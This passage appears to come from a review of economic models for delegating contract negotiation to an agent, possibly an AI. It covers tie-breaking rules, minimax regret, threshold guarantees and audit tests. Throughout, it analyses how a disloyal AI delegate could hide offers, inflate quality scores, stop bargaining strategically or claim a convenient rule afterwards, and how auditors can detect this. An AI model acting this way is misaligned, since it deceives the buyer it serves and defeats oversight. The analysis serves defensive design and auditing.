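The threshold of 0.29 depends on every state being equally likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and considers a principal who knows that the state lies between 0 and 1 but not how likely each value is. The principal wants the rule that keeps the largest expected loss in any state as small as possible. A principal who knew the state would lose nothing, so this loss is also the principal's regret, and maximin and minimax regret recommend the same rule. On the buyer's menu, however, the two criteria recommend different deals because the best available score varies with the weights, from 68.3 to 90.

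Without randomisation, the lowest worst-case loss the principal can guarantee is the smaller of *b*² and 1/4. Full discretion achieves it when *b* is at most 1/2, and the fixed action 1/2 achieves it when *b* is larger. If the delegate takes the same action in every state, that action is at least 1/2 away from one of the extreme states, so the worst loss is at least 1/4. If its action varies, then in some state it gets exactly what it favours, or something even further from what the principal needs, and the loss is at least *b*². A cap at 1 − *b* also has a worst loss of *b*² when *b* is at most 1/2, so a cautious principal can add the cap, in case the states are evenly spread, without weakening its guarantee.

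Randomisation improves the guarantee. With *b* = 1/2, one of the paper's examples permits only the action 1/4 with probability one third, and anything from 1/2 to 1 with probability two thirds. The single action does well when the state is low and the range does well when it is high, so the largest expected loss falls from 1/4 to 3/16. The best rule of all always offers a default action, excludes a band of actions just above it, and sometimes adds a range beyond the band, with endpoints drawn at random. The default is

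*a*₀ = *b*(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/*b*))

and the largest expected loss is *a*₀². For *b* = 1/2 the default is 0.41, the excluded band runs up to 0.59, and the guarantee is 0.17. At *b* = 0.2, however, the guarantee is 0.0393, barely better than the 0.04 of full discretion.

He and colleagues also prove that this rule remains optimal if the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias. That makes the result more useful, because a principal can rarely measure its delegate's bias. The proof still assumes that the direction of the bias is known and that every loss is a squared distance.

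McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, let the bias grow or shrink with the state. They find that a fixed action is best, even among randomised rules, when the lowest action the delegate ever favours is at least as high as the highest action the principal could ever need. In the warranty example, this requires *b* to be at least 1, which means the delegate favours at least five years for a buyer who needs none. With any smaller constant bias, some randomised discretion gives a better guarantee than a fixed action.

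### Delegates with unknown loyalties

A principal who delegates many similar decisions can set a rule that restricts them all together. Frankel (2011), in *Aligned Delegation*, assumes that the principal has beliefs about the states but doesn't know the delegate's preferences, and looks for the rule that does best against the worst possible delegate. If the two sides agree only that higher states call for higher actions, and the delegate's preferences could be extreme, the best rule is a ranking, such as a strict grading curve. If a school requires that the top 10% of students get an A and the next 15% an A-minus, a harsh teacher ranks the students in the same order as a lenient one. Frankel calls this aligned delegation because every type of delegate acts as if it shared the principal's preferences.

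A budget does better than a ranking if the losses are squared distances and the delegate has a constant bias of unknown size. Under a budget, a teacher may give any grades that average 3.0, or a supervisor may divide $150,000 of bonuses as they see fit. A budget works badly if the delegate might favour extreme or middling actions, and for that case Frankel proposes fixing the spread of the actions as well as their average.

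A firm whose delegate signs a hundred supply contracts a year could use the same idea by fixing how many carry a long warranty and letting the delegate decide which. But Frankel's model assumes that the delegate has the same preferences in every decision. A delegate that favours one seller violates this assumption and could fill the quota with other sellers' contracts, whether or not their goods were likely to break.

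The principal may not know whether an AI delegate is on its side. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) models a designer who can let an AI choose which patients to treat. Treating a patient scores +1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. The designer knows the success rate in each group of patients and can fix the share treated.

In a group where treatment helps 40% of patients, a designer who distrusts the AI treats nobody and scores zero. If the designer instead lets the AI choose 40% of the group to treat, and the AI can tell from the patient data who would benefit, an aligned AI scores 0.4 per patient and a misaligned one scores −0.4. With unrestricted data, the designer should therefore rely on the AI only if they give the best case more weight than the worst. Restricting the data can improve this trade-off. For this group, the designer should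 keep the data clear about who would benefit but may blur who would be harmed. As the designer accepts more risk, they rely on the AI first in groups with success rates near 50%, where the designer's own information helps least. By analogy, a buyer should first allow discretion between deals that the buyer's instructions rank almost equally.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* how much of its decision-making a principal should hand over. Handing over every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment, meaning that the principal would agree with the delegate's preferences between options if it learned exactly what the delegate believed and valued. Handing over one kind of decision can benefit the principal despite serious misalignment, if the delegate is well enough informed or can reach options that the principal cannot.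 Both results assume that the two sides maximise expected utility. They suggest letting the delegate find suppliers and bargain with them, where its skill matters most, and using a rule to make the final choice.

### Choosing from a list of options

The single-scale models assume that the principal can always permit something slightly higher or lower. A menu of contracts is closer to the model in *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2022). In that model, each option has a value that both sides share but only the delegate can see, plus a fixed bias that the principal knows. The delegate picks the permitted option with the highest sum of value and bias.

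The simplest policy bans every option whose bias exceeds a threshold, much as a buyer might ban deals that pay the delegate's maker a large commission. Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that the best threshold gets at least a third of the expected value of the best possible list of permitted options. The proof assumes that the options' values are independent and that any outside option the principal cannot ban has a fixed value. The guarantee weakens if either assumption fails. The values of contracts are usually not independent, because evidence that the buyer needs a long warranty makes every deal with a long warranty more valuable.

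Even with the best list of permitted options, a biased delegate may do much worse than a loyal one. In a version of their example with ten options, each option has a 10% chance of being worth almost 1 and is otherwise worthless, and the delegate's bias toward each option is 1 higher than toward the one before. A loyal delegate would find a valuable option 65% of the time. The biased delegate takes the permitted option it is most biased toward, whatever the options are worth, so under any list it succeeds 10% of the time, the same rate as if the principal had named one option in advance.

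### The worst loss on the five deals

The table shows the buyer's loss, measured as regret, on the five-deal menu, assuming that an unbound delegate signs the undominated deal worst for the buyer.

| Buyer's real weights | Unbound delegate | Lexicographic (A) | Centroid weights or minimax regret (B) | Maximin (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | 30 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Price and delivery equal | 15 | 15 | 0 | 10 |
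| All equal | 28.3 | 28.3 | 11.7 | 0 |
| Largest loss | 30 | 28.3 | 20 | 30 |

In every row, each rule does at least as well as the unbound delegate, because each rule picks an undominated deal that the delegate could also have signed. But the largest loss under maximin is 30 points, the same as with no rule, and the lexicographic rule reduces it only to 28.3. Fixing a rule stops the delegate's interests from deciding which buyers suffer the largest loss, but doesn't by itself reduce that loss. An unbound delegate that wants to protect the seller's price can sign C for a buyer it knows cares only about price, because C is bad for that buyer. Maximin also picks C for that buyer, but it would pick C too for a buyer who cares equally about all three issues and would lose nothing. Only minimax regret is designed to reduce the largest loss, and centroid weights match it here because they happen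 to pick the same deal.

All these figures take the menu as given, but a delegate may reveal only some of the options it has found. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023) studies this problem using minimax regret.

Whether the buyer should give up discretion depends on how likely the delegate is to be disloyal. Suppose the buyer weights all issues equally and the delegate knows this. A loyal delegate signs C, which gives the buyer 68.3 points, and one that wants to spare the seller warranty costs signs A, which gives the buyer 40. A rule that picks B gives the buyer 56.7 points for certain. If the chance of disloyalty is *q*, discretion gives 68.3 − 28.3*q* on average, so the rule is better when *q* is above 41%. For a buyer who cares only about price, a loyal delegate gives 90 points, a disloyal one 60 and the rule 70, so the rule is better when *q* is above 67%. If price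 and delivery count equally, B is the best deal and discretion can't improve on it.

The 41% and 67% thresholds apply when a loyal delegate knows the buyer's weights exactly. If it knows only how the buyer ranks the issues, it can do no better than apply a sensible rule itself, so any risk of disloyalty makes it better to fix that rule in advance.

Randomising also reduces the largest expected loss on this menu, to 14.6 points for a lottery that signs A with probability 51% and C with probability 49%, compared with 20 for B. The lottery suits a firm that signs many similar contracts better than a buyer who signs one, because a single draw can still lose 30 points.

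### Where the one-dimensional model fits poorly

A cap on warranty length restrains a delegate that always errs towards too long a warranty. The buyer's menu has no single scale on which a delegate that favours the seller always errs in the same direction, since such a delegate may prefer either A or C. Requiring a warranty score of at least 30 rules out A and E, but C remains and the largest loss is still 30. Requiring a price score of at least 70 rules out C but leaves A, with a largest loss of 28.3. Imposing both limits leaves only B, so the delegate has no discretion. The buyer could hardly have chosen those two numbers without seeing the menu first.

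Separate limits can also waste the delegate's information. An example in Kleiner's *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) has two independent issues with uniform states and the same bias on each. If the bias is at least 1/2, a principal that treats the issues separately should fix both actions, for a total expected loss of 1/6. The principal does better by fixing the sum of the two actions and letting the delegate choose the difference, because the delegate wants more of both but agrees with the principal about which issue needs more. With the sum fixed at 1, each action misses its state by half the distance between 1 and the sum of the states, and the total expected loss falls to 1/12. A strict priority order or a fixed set of weights does not allow this kind of trade.

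How the principal should link issues depends on what it doesn't know. When Kleiner's bias is below 1/2, the best permitted set has a curved boundary with a dent. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) instead assumes that the delegate's preferences are uncertain and judges each set by its worst case. It finds that, for broad classes of uncertainty, the best sets are convex (they have no gaps or dents), and that agreement on enough issues justifies full discretion on all of them. McGovern and colleagues show that linking issues gains nothing when the principal has no idea how the states are distributed and the preferences on each issue have the same form, because in the worst case every issue has the same state and the delegate knows nothing useful about which issue needs more. None of these results transfers directly to a menu of five contracts, where the buyer can't sign an average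 of A and B.

The models also assume that there is a correct action for the delegate to discover, which isn't true if the buyer has no settled trade-off between delivery and warranty. The delegate may still know useful facts about the goods, such as how often this seller's machines break down, but its judgement of how much a breakdown should count against a late delivery is no better grounded than a fixed rule.

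## How the delegate and the counterpart can still steer the result

A tie-breaking rule chooses among the available deals, but the delegate and the seller largely determine which deals those are. Park (2026) notes in *Behavioural feasible set* that an AI system that proposes the options can gain real authority over a decision even when managers keep the formal sign-off. Replacing the manager's sign-off with a fixed rule doesn't change this. The delegate can leave deals unreported, misstate how good they are, or stop bargaining when it suits the delegate. A seller that knows the rule can also design offers to fit it.

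### Deals left off the menu

When the delegate reports all five deals, maximin picks C. If the delegate leaves out C, maximin picks B and the buyer's warranty score falls from 85 to 30, even though the delegate has applied the rule correctly to every deal it reported.

The table shows the smallest number of deals the delegate must hide to make each rule pick each deal.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
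|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic, price first | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Centroid weights | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Maximin | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Minimax regret | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Under the first three rules, the delegate has to hide every deal that ranks above the one it wants. Minimax regret is easier to steer, because removing one deal changes the regret of the others. For example, hiding C and E produces A, even though B is still on the menu. Under any rule, a delegate can determine the result by reporting only one deal.

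*A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies a principal who can check the project the delegate picks but doesn't know what else was available. The principal's best policy is to set a threshold that forbids some projects that would have benefited it. The principal loses almost nothing by forbidding a barely worthwhile project, and the delegate may then choose a much better one.

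The threshold should be stricter for projects that benefit the delegate more, and when the delegate is likely to have more projects to choose from. In one of Armstrong and Vickers's examples, the delegate's gain is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the principal's between −1 and 1. If the delegate finds two projects on average, a project that gives it the maximum gain must be worth at least 0.33 to the principal. If the delegate finds ten on average, the minimum is 0.71.

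The buyer could add a similar threshold to the maximin rule by refusing any deal whose lowest score is below 58. B's lowest score is 56.7, so a delegate that hides C would get no deal, and it will report C if it prefers C to no deal. But the buyer loses B whenever C really is unavailable. Suppose that getting no deal is worth zero and that the delegate would always hide C without the threshold. A buyer with weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) values B at 62 and C at 65, so the threshold raises that buyer's expected value only if C is available more than 95% of the time. For a buyer who weights the issues equally, C must be available more than 83% of the time.

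Guo and Shmaya look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, and their rule replaces outright refusal with a chance of acceptance. If the delegate proposes one project, the principal accepts it for certain when it is good enough, and otherwise with a probability that falls as the delegate's gain rises. If the delegate proposes several, the principal chooses among them at random, using the probabilities that are best for itself while giving the delegate the same expected gain as its best single proposal would have brought.

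For example, suppose the delegate gains 1 from B and 0.4 from C, and the principal would accept B alone with probability 70%. Proposing B alone gives the delegate 0.7 on average, and so does proposing both if the principal then picks B or C with equal probability. The delegate loses nothing by revealing C, while a buyer with equal weights gets 62.5 points on average instead of 39.7. Guo and Shmaya show that allowing two proposals achieves as much as allowing any number. The principal must be willing to reject everything, though, because otherwise the delegate will propose only its favourite.

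*Iterated Revelation* (Piermont, 2023) instead relies on a promise that whoever reveals new options can insist on keeping the earlier contract. In one example, an investor who knows only simple contracts would get 3 and the broker 2. If the broker explained how to make the contract depend on exchange rates, the investor would choose one worth 5 to the investor and 1 to the broker, so the broker says nothing. With the promise, the investor's best proposal is worth 4 to the investor and 3 to the broker, so the broker has a reason to speak. Piermont proves that any scheme that brings full disclosure is equivalent to a series of such promises. The investor must leave the broker part of the gain. A delegate that prefers B to C would veto the switch to C, so this promise would not help a buyer who wants the longer warranty.

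### What an acceptance threshold guarantees

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, calculate how much value a principal can protect by accepting only proposals worth at least a set threshold to it. The delegate examines a known number of independent options and proposes one, and the principal can check what that proposal is worth to itself. There is always a threshold that, whatever the delegate wants, guarantees the principal on average at least half of what it would get by seeing every option and choosing its favourite.

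The argument is short if values vary continuously. Set the threshold *t* so that the best option exceeds it half the time.

1. Some option passes half the time, and whichever one the delegate proposes is worth at least *t*. This contributes at least *t*/2.
2. When only one option passes, the delegate has to propose it, so the principal also gets the whole amount by which it exceeds *t*. For any given option, the chance that no other option passes is at least half.
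3. The principal therefore gets at least half of *t* plus half of the expected excess of the best option over *t*. Together these are at least half the expected value of the best option.

The threshold often does much better than half. Suppose the delegate finds five deals whose values to the buyer are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 100, and it always proposes the acceptable deal that is worst for the buyer. With no threshold, the buyer gets 17 points on average. With a threshold of 65, the buyer averages 69, although no deal passes about 12% of the time. A buyer who could see all five deals would average 83.

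Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove stronger guarantees if the two sides' values are independent. The share then rises to about 63%. With many options, it rises to nearly 75% if the principal can also see the delegate's gain and demand more when that gain is large. The basic threshold depends on how many options the delegate examined but not on the delegate's gain, so they suggest that knowing the search effort matters more than knowing the gain. If the buyer has no exact weights, all these guarantees apply only to the score the rule uses, so a deal with half the best centroid score may give the buyer much less than half the value of the deal they would have preferred.

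The guarantee is weaker when the delegate puts together a package, such as several contracts under one budget. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed menu can secure more than 29/70 (about 41%) of the best package's expected value. The previous best guarantee was 11%. The paper also proves that no rule can guarantee 48.2%, even if the rule is randomized and designed with knowledge of the delegate's preferences. A single threshold on the package's total value guarantees 30%.

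Sending several delegates can help too. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* describes a result by Curtis Bechtel and Shaddin Dughmi in which the guaranteed share approaches 100% as the number of delegates grows. The result assumes that the delegates have similar sets of options and that only the one whose proposal wins gains anything. Copies of one AI system might not compete this way if their maker profits whichever copy wins.

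### Options the principal has never heard of

To set a good threshold, the principal needs to know what kinds of deals are possible. In *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, Auster and Pavoni (2024) study a principal who can permit only the actions it knows about, while the delegate decides which others to reveal. They find that a biased delegate hides moderate options so that the principal will accept a more extreme one.

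In the earlier warranty example, the best policy against a delegate that favours one extra year was a cap of four years (48 months). If the buyer has never heard of terms near four years, the delegate does best to hide everything between about 38 and 58 months. The buyer's nearest substitutes for the four-year cap are then 38 and 58 months, which are equally far from it.

The buyer's expected loss is 0.036 with or without a ban on the 58-month term, and Auster and Pavoni assume that an indifferent principal permits it. The loss is 0.029 under the four-year cap and 0.040 under full discretion, so hiding these terms removes most of the cap's benefit. If the buyer already knew about the four-year term, the delegate would gain nothing by hiding any others.

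On the five-deal menu, B is the moderate deal. Hiding it moves the choice to C under centroid weights and to E under minimax regret. There is some evidence that human advisers also hide moderate options. Auster and Pavoni surveyed about 1,400 Italian retail investors and found that less knowledgeable investors were offered fewer products, which they perceived as more extreme. The data are self-reported, and advisers might have had other reasons for offering a short list.

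The wording of the mandate also affects whether the delegate discloses options. If the principal lists only what it forbids, the delegate can take any option the principal doesn't know about and has no reason to reveal it. If the principal instead lists what it permits, the delegate has a reason to disclose options missing from the list.

### Scores that the delegate supplies

Unlike a price, the quality of a warranty is a matter of judgment. Burguet and Che (2004), in *Competitive procurement with corruption*, model a buyer whose agent assesses the quality of two firms' bids. The agent can overstate a firm's quality by up to *m* points and favours the firm that offers the larger bribe. If *m* is small, the more efficient firm still wins, and the buyer benefits because that firm has to improve its offer to be sure of winning. If *m* is large, the less efficient firm sometimes wins, and prices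 rise.

Small misstatements can also change the choice on the buyer's menu. Under maximin, scoring B's warranty at 41 instead of 30 moves the choice from C to B. Under minimax regret, adding the same 11 points to E's warranty score moves the choice from B to E. Under centroid weights, a delegate has to add 15 points to A's delivery score or 36 to its warranty score to get A chosen. The price-first rule picks A whatever the delegate reports about delivery and warranty.

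Burguet and Che advise the buyer to give quality less weight than it deserves. Wang (2020), in *Quality manipulation and limit corruption in competitive procurement*, gives the same advice in a model where the agent also verifies the quality delivered. A price-first rule is the extreme version of this advice.

But Huang and Xia (2019), in *Procurement auctions under quality manipulation corruption*, find that the opposite can be right when the agent's favourite is fixed in advance and is the less efficient firm. If the agent can greatly exaggerate the favourite's quality, the buyer may do better by giving quality extra weight, so that the efficient firm wins by offering more of it. The buyer then pays for more quality than it wants. An AI delegate whose maker has a long-standing partner among the sellers is closer to this case than to one in which sellers compete to bribe the agent.

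The buyer could also check the scores itself, at a cost. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025), the delegate can lie about an option's value. Inspecting only the proposed option can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best possible procedure, because the cost of inspection may cancel out the gain. The principal can instead choose between that method and taking the option that looks best beforehand, using whichever has the higher expected value. If delegation is free, this achieves at least a third of what the best procedure would.

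### When bargaining stops

A delegate can end the negotiation before a deal appears, which has the same result as hiding the deal. The table is for offers that arrive in the order A, E, B, D, C.

| Offers so far | Price first | Centroid weights | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | A |
| A, E | A | A | E | A |
| A, E, B | A | B | B | E |
| A, E, B, D | A | B | B | E |
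| All five | A | B | C | B |

Under maximin, the delegate can get A, E, B or C by choosing when to stop. The price-first rule seems safe here only because A arrives first. If the deals arrive in reverse order, maximin picks C at every stage, while under the price-first rule the delegate can get any of the five deals by choosing when to stop.

A strict acceptance threshold can reduce the effort that the principal gets from the delegate. In Armstrong and Vickers's second model, the delegate pays for its own search. A stricter threshold makes it settle for a deal it likes less and, if it cares about delay, search less intensively. To encourage search, the principal may have to permit some deals it would rather not have. The same trade-off might arise with an AI delegate if its maker pays for the computing time.

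A minimum number of offers is a simple rule, but the delegate can meet it with poor ones. If the buyer asks for three, the delegate can bring A, E and a near copy of A. Armstrong and Vickers note that a principal can force full disclosure if it knows exactly how many projects exist, but the method fails when the number is uncertain or the delegate can invent extra projects. Kleinberg and Kleinberg's guarantee assumes that each option the delegate examines is drawn independently. Requiring the delegate to approach a given number of separate sellers would fit that assumption better than requiring a number of offers from one seller.

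Paying the delegate based on results can help when the principal is able to do so. Durandard, Vaidya and Xu (2025), in *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search*, consider a principal who knows only one of the searcher's projects and wants the best worst-case result. The contracts that achieve this pay the searcher only when the result exceeds a threshold, which keeps further search worthwhile. A firm could pay a negotiation service this way, but the service would then have a stronger reason to inflate its scores.

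### Offers designed around the rule

A seller that knows the rule can steer the result without the delegate's help. The next table gives one offer that does this for each rule, and shows what the change is worth to a buyer with weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). This buyer would value C most, at 65.

| Rule | Choice before | Seller adds | Choice after | Buyer's score before | Buyer's score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
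| Lexicographic, price first | A | (91, 0, 0) | The new offer | 53 | 45.5 |
| Centroid weights | B | (100, 17, 0) | The new offer | 62 | 55.1 |
| Maximin | C | (61, 61, 61) | The new offer | 65 | 61 |
| Minimax regret | B | (98, 0, 0) | E | 62 | 54.6 |

Under the price-first rule, a seller can beat A by giving up one point on price and taking back everything A offered on delivery and warranty. Centroid weights make winning harder because the seller has to offer the best price among the deals and some points on delivery. Under maximin, the seller can cut C's warranty by 24 points if it adds one point each on price and delivery. Which of these offers would be worthwhile for a real seller depends on its costs.

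Under minimax regret, the seller can change the choice by adding a decoy, an offer that the rule won't pick. The offer of (98, 0, 0) increases B's largest shortfall to 28 points, while E's stays at 23.3, so the rule switches to E. Any price score above 93.3 has the same effect. Requiring sellers to honour their offers would not deter this, because the seller knows that the rule won't pick the decoy. Under the other three rules, the seller must be prepared to deliver any offer that changes the choice.

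One defence is to set minimum levels on the lower-ranked issues. Suppose the buyer keeps the price-first rule but requires at least 40 points for delivery and 30 for warranty. This excludes A, E and (91, 0, 0), and the rule picks B. But a seller that knows the minimums can win with (71, 40, 30), which this buyer values at 53.5, less than B but more than the 45.5 it would get without the minimums. A buyer who cares only about price does worse with the minimums, getting 71 instead of 91. If the minimums are too high, there may be no deal at all.

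Huang and Xia cite a proof by the economists John Asker and Estelle Cantillon that an announced scoring rule serves a buyer better than a minimum quality standard with competition on price, because sellers compete harder when they can choose their own quality. Huang and Xia show that this advantage disappears if the buyer's delegate can inflate quality scores, so the case for minimum standards is stronger when the buyer distrusts the delegate's assessments.

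Another possible defence is a tolerance. If the rule ignores price differences under two points, A beats (91, 0, 0) on delivery, although (92, 0, 0) still wins. But a tolerance can create the kind of cycle described earlier, in which each of three deals loses to another. A delegate that compares those deals two at a time always ends up with the one that arrives last, so whoever controls the order of offers controls the result. Burguet and Che find the same kind of cycle among bids, because a higher bribe lets a firm win with a price up to *m* worse than its rival's. Fixed price bands avoid cycles, but a seller that knows where a band begins can offer a price just inside it.

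Secrecy would make all these offers harder to design, but it would also prevent honest sellers from learning which concessions the buyer values. According to Huang and Xia, Asker and Cantillon also show that an announced scoring rule serves the buyer better than an auction in which the buyer commits to no rule and chooses the winner afterwards. A seller could also infer a secret rule from the delegate's replies. The principal would have to deposit a sealed copy of the rule with a third party before bargaining begins, so that neither the principal nor the delegate could change it later.

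### Commitment as bargaining strength

Sometimes it helps if the other side knows the rule. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up the freedom to concede. One method he described is to send an agent whose instructions are hard to change. If the other side believes that the agent can't accept less, it has to offer more or lose the deal.

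A tie-breaking rule alone doesn't provide this strength. Suppose the seller would accept A, B, C or E but prefers C because it has the highest price. If the seller offers only C, every rule in this section picks C. If the seller knows that the price score must be at least 70, it has to offer B, E or A to make a sale.

If the seller then offers B, a buyer who cares only about price gains 10 points. But a buyer with weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gets 62 instead of 65, and one who weights all issues equally gets 56.7 instead of 68.3. A commitment therefore helps only if the principal commits to something it wants, which is difficult when its preferences are vague. It can also backfire if the seller has made an incompatible commitment, because neither side can then accept the other's terms.

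The commitment must also be credible. Huang and Xia describe a 1993 result by Yeon-Koo Che, in which a buyer gains by announcing a scoring rule that understates how much it values quality. This works only if the buyer can bind itself to the rule. Otherwise it will choose by its real preferences once the bids arrive, and the sellers will expect this. Armstrong and Vickers's thresholds have the same problem, because a principal whose delegate reports no acceptable deal will be tempted to lower the threshold.

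A clause that allows exceptions weakens the commitment but can still be useful. Auster and Pavoni find conditions under which a principal with limited knowledge benefits from letting the delegate propose new options later, if the delegate's initial disclosures stay the same. But those disclosures may change, because the delegate can hold options back and reveal each one only when it suits the occasion.

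A principal can combine commitment with some secrecy by publishing its minimum terms and keeping the ranking of acceptable deals private. The seller then knows what it must offer to make any sale, but not how small a price improvement would be enough to win.

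## What a signed deal can prove about compliance

A disloyal delegate gains from hiding a deal only if nobody finds out, which depends on what an auditor can see. An auditor is anyone who checks the delegate's work after signing, whether the buyer's own staff or an outside firm. The auditor might have only the contract, the contract and some or all of the competing offers, or hundreds of contracts without any offers.

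### The contract alone

Suppose the buyer fixed the price-first rule and the delegate signed B. If all five deals on the menu were available, that is a breach, because A and E are cheaper. But B was the right choice if no seller offered A or E, and the signed contract is the same in both cases. B also complies with maximin if C was never offered. Even D, which B dominates, is the correct choice under every rule if it was the only offer.

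*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) describes the same problem for economists who try to infer people's preferences from their choices. A person may have chosen an option only because they overlooked all the others, so the choice reveals no preference unless the economist knows something about which options the person considered.

The contract can at most change how likely it is that the delegate followed a particular rule. Of the menus that can be drawn from the five deals, 16 include B. The price-first rule picks B from 4 of them, maximin from 8, minimax regret from 10 and centroid weights from all 16. If all the menus were equally likely, a contract for B would be four-to-one evidence for centroid weights over price-first. That assumption is hard to defend when the delegate influences the menu.

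A contract shows whether the delegate respected fixed limits. Under the earlier minimums of 40 points for delivery and 30 for warranty, signing A or E is a breach no matter which other deals were available. This is a reason to state some instructions as limits.

### The contract and the complete menu

An auditor who has every offer that was open at signing can apply the rule again and compare the result with the signed deal. The auditor also needs the scores, the scale endpoints, the limits on the weights and the procedure for exact ties, as they stood before bargaining began. A delegate that signed B from the full menu broke its rule if that rule was price-first or maximin, and complied if it was centroid weights or minimax regret.

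A signed deal that doesn't match the pre-committed rule does not prove dishonesty. In *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, Grigoryan and Möller (2023) cite an official audit of Chicago school admissions in which nearly 6,900 of more than 18,200 elementary-grade admissions failed. Some principals had favoured particular children, but others didn't know all the rules, and some failures may have been paperwork errors.

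A match also doesn't show why the delegate signed the deal. A delegate that took a bribe to sign B passes the check if the rule was centroid weights, because that rule picks B anyway. The buyer therefore loses nothing on that contract, but it might not want to use the delegate again.

The check is much weaker if the buyer fixed no rule and the delegate names one afterwards. A delegate that signed B can say it used centroid weights or minimax regret, whichever suits it. Testing it on the same menu without C would distinguish the two, since centroid weights still pick B but minimax regret picks E. The two menus together distinguish all four deterministic rules: price-first picks A both times, centroid weights pick B both times, maximin picks C and then B, and minimax regret picks B and then E. They can't exclude a fifth rule that nobody has thought of.

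### Some of the offers

With an incomplete menu, the auditor can sometimes prove a breach but can't prove compliance. Suppose the delegate signed B under the price-first rule, and the auditor finds an email in which a seller offers E. If that offer was still open, the delegate broke the rule, and finding more offers wouldn't change that. If the auditor finds only C and D, B looks correct, but an offer that ranks above it, such as A, may be missing from the file.

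This works for the price-first rule, centroid weights and maximin because each ranks any two deals the same way regardless of what else is available. Under minimax regret, adding a third deal can reverse the ranking. If the auditor finds only B and C, the rule picks C, because C is at most 10 points behind and B is 11.7 points behind under equal weights. If A is added, C's largest shortfall rises to 30 and B's only to 20, so the rule picks B. An auditor who missed A would therefore wrongly conclude that a delegate who signed B had broken the rule.

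Anderson and Zachary (2022) say in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that public bodies planning infrastructure often like minimax regret because a clear procedure avoids any suggestion of favouritism. That advantage shrinks when the records are incomplete, because an auditor can then rarely tell whether the procedure was followed.

An auditor can get around this in two ways. The first applies when a known offer scores higher than the signed deal at all three corners of the weight set, as B does against D. That offer has less regret on any menu, so the breach is certain. The second uses a condition in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), under which adding an option that is never strictly the best can't change the choice unless the new option is itself chosen. A missing offer can therefore change the known offers' regret only if it is the best deal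 at one of the corners. If the auditor can establish from other sources that the best scores available at the corners were 90, 70 and 68.3, C's regret is 30 and B's is 20, and signing C while B was open is a breach, even if the auditor never learns of D and E.

### Many contracts and no menus

If a firm has hundreds of contracts on file but no record of the losing offers, an auditor can still look for patterns, such as one seller winning unusually often or prices worse than the rule should produce.

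Suppose the rule is price-first, and each negotiation produces five offers whose price scores are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 100. The best of five averages 83. If 100 contracts average only 75, the gap is about six standard errors, too large to plausibly be bad luck. But an honest delegate that found only three offers each time would also average 75. Its prices would have exactly the same distribution as those of a delegate that found five offers and deleted two at random before applying the rule, so more contracts would not help distinguish them. The pattern is a good reason to ask for the missing files, but it doesn't justify much more than that.

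### Testing for a rule that nobody has disclosed

If the auditor does have menus, and many of them, choice theory offers tests for whole families of rules. Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, study a two-step procedure in which one criterion removes inferior options and another picks from those that remain, always in the same order. They prove that choices from every possible menu fit some procedure of this kind if and only if they meet two conditions:

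- Expansion: an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen when the menus are combined.
- Weak WARP (a weaker form of the weak axiom of revealed preference): if *x* is chosen over *y* when only those two are available, and also from a large menu containing both, then *y* is never chosen from a menu in between that includes *x*.

A strict lexicographic rule passes a harder test, because removing a losing deal never changes its choice. As Manzini and Mariotti note, a two-step procedure departs from an ordinary ranking only when the first criterion leaves some pairs undecided. A price tolerance leaves deals with close prices undecided. Suppose a rule first removes any deal at least two points worse on price than another, then chooses the best remaining deal on delivery. The three deals that formed a cycle earlier scored (73, 10), (71.5, 20) and (70, 30) on price and delivery. With all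 three available, the rule removes the third on price and chooses the second on delivery. Without the first deal, it chooses the third. An auditor who expected an ordinary ranking would treat this reversal as a breach, although the delegate applied its rule correctly both times.

Under any fixed sequence of criteria, however long, an option that beats each of the others in pairs also wins when all are available. On the buyer's menu, minimax regret picks A over B, A over C, and C over B, but it picks B when all three are available. An auditor who sees those four choices can exclude every rule that ranks deals in a single order and every rule that eliminates deals by a fixed sequence of criteria.

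These results assume that an observer sees a choice from every possible menu. De Clippel and Rozen (2021), in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, point out that ten options make 1,013 menus, so they work out what follows from seeing choices from only a few. One of their examples closely resembles a tie-breaking rule. A diner has incomplete preferences over dishes and picks the cheapest dish that no other dish on the menu beats. The observer knows the prices but not the preferences.

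Suppose the diner orders an expensive dish although three cheaper ones, *a*, *b* and *d*, are on the menu. Under the rule, each cheaper dish must lose to something else on the menu. If the diner has elsewhere chosen *a* over the expensive dish, then *a* must lose to *b* or *d*. In de Clippel and Rozen's example, six choices show that *a* loses to *b* or *d*, *b* loses to *a* or *d*, and *d* loses to *a* or *b*. That would require a cycle, which the theory doesn't allow, so the diner can't be following the rule. Without seeing the principal's instructions, an auditor could use the same reasoning to refute a delegate's claim that it took "the cheapest undominated deal".

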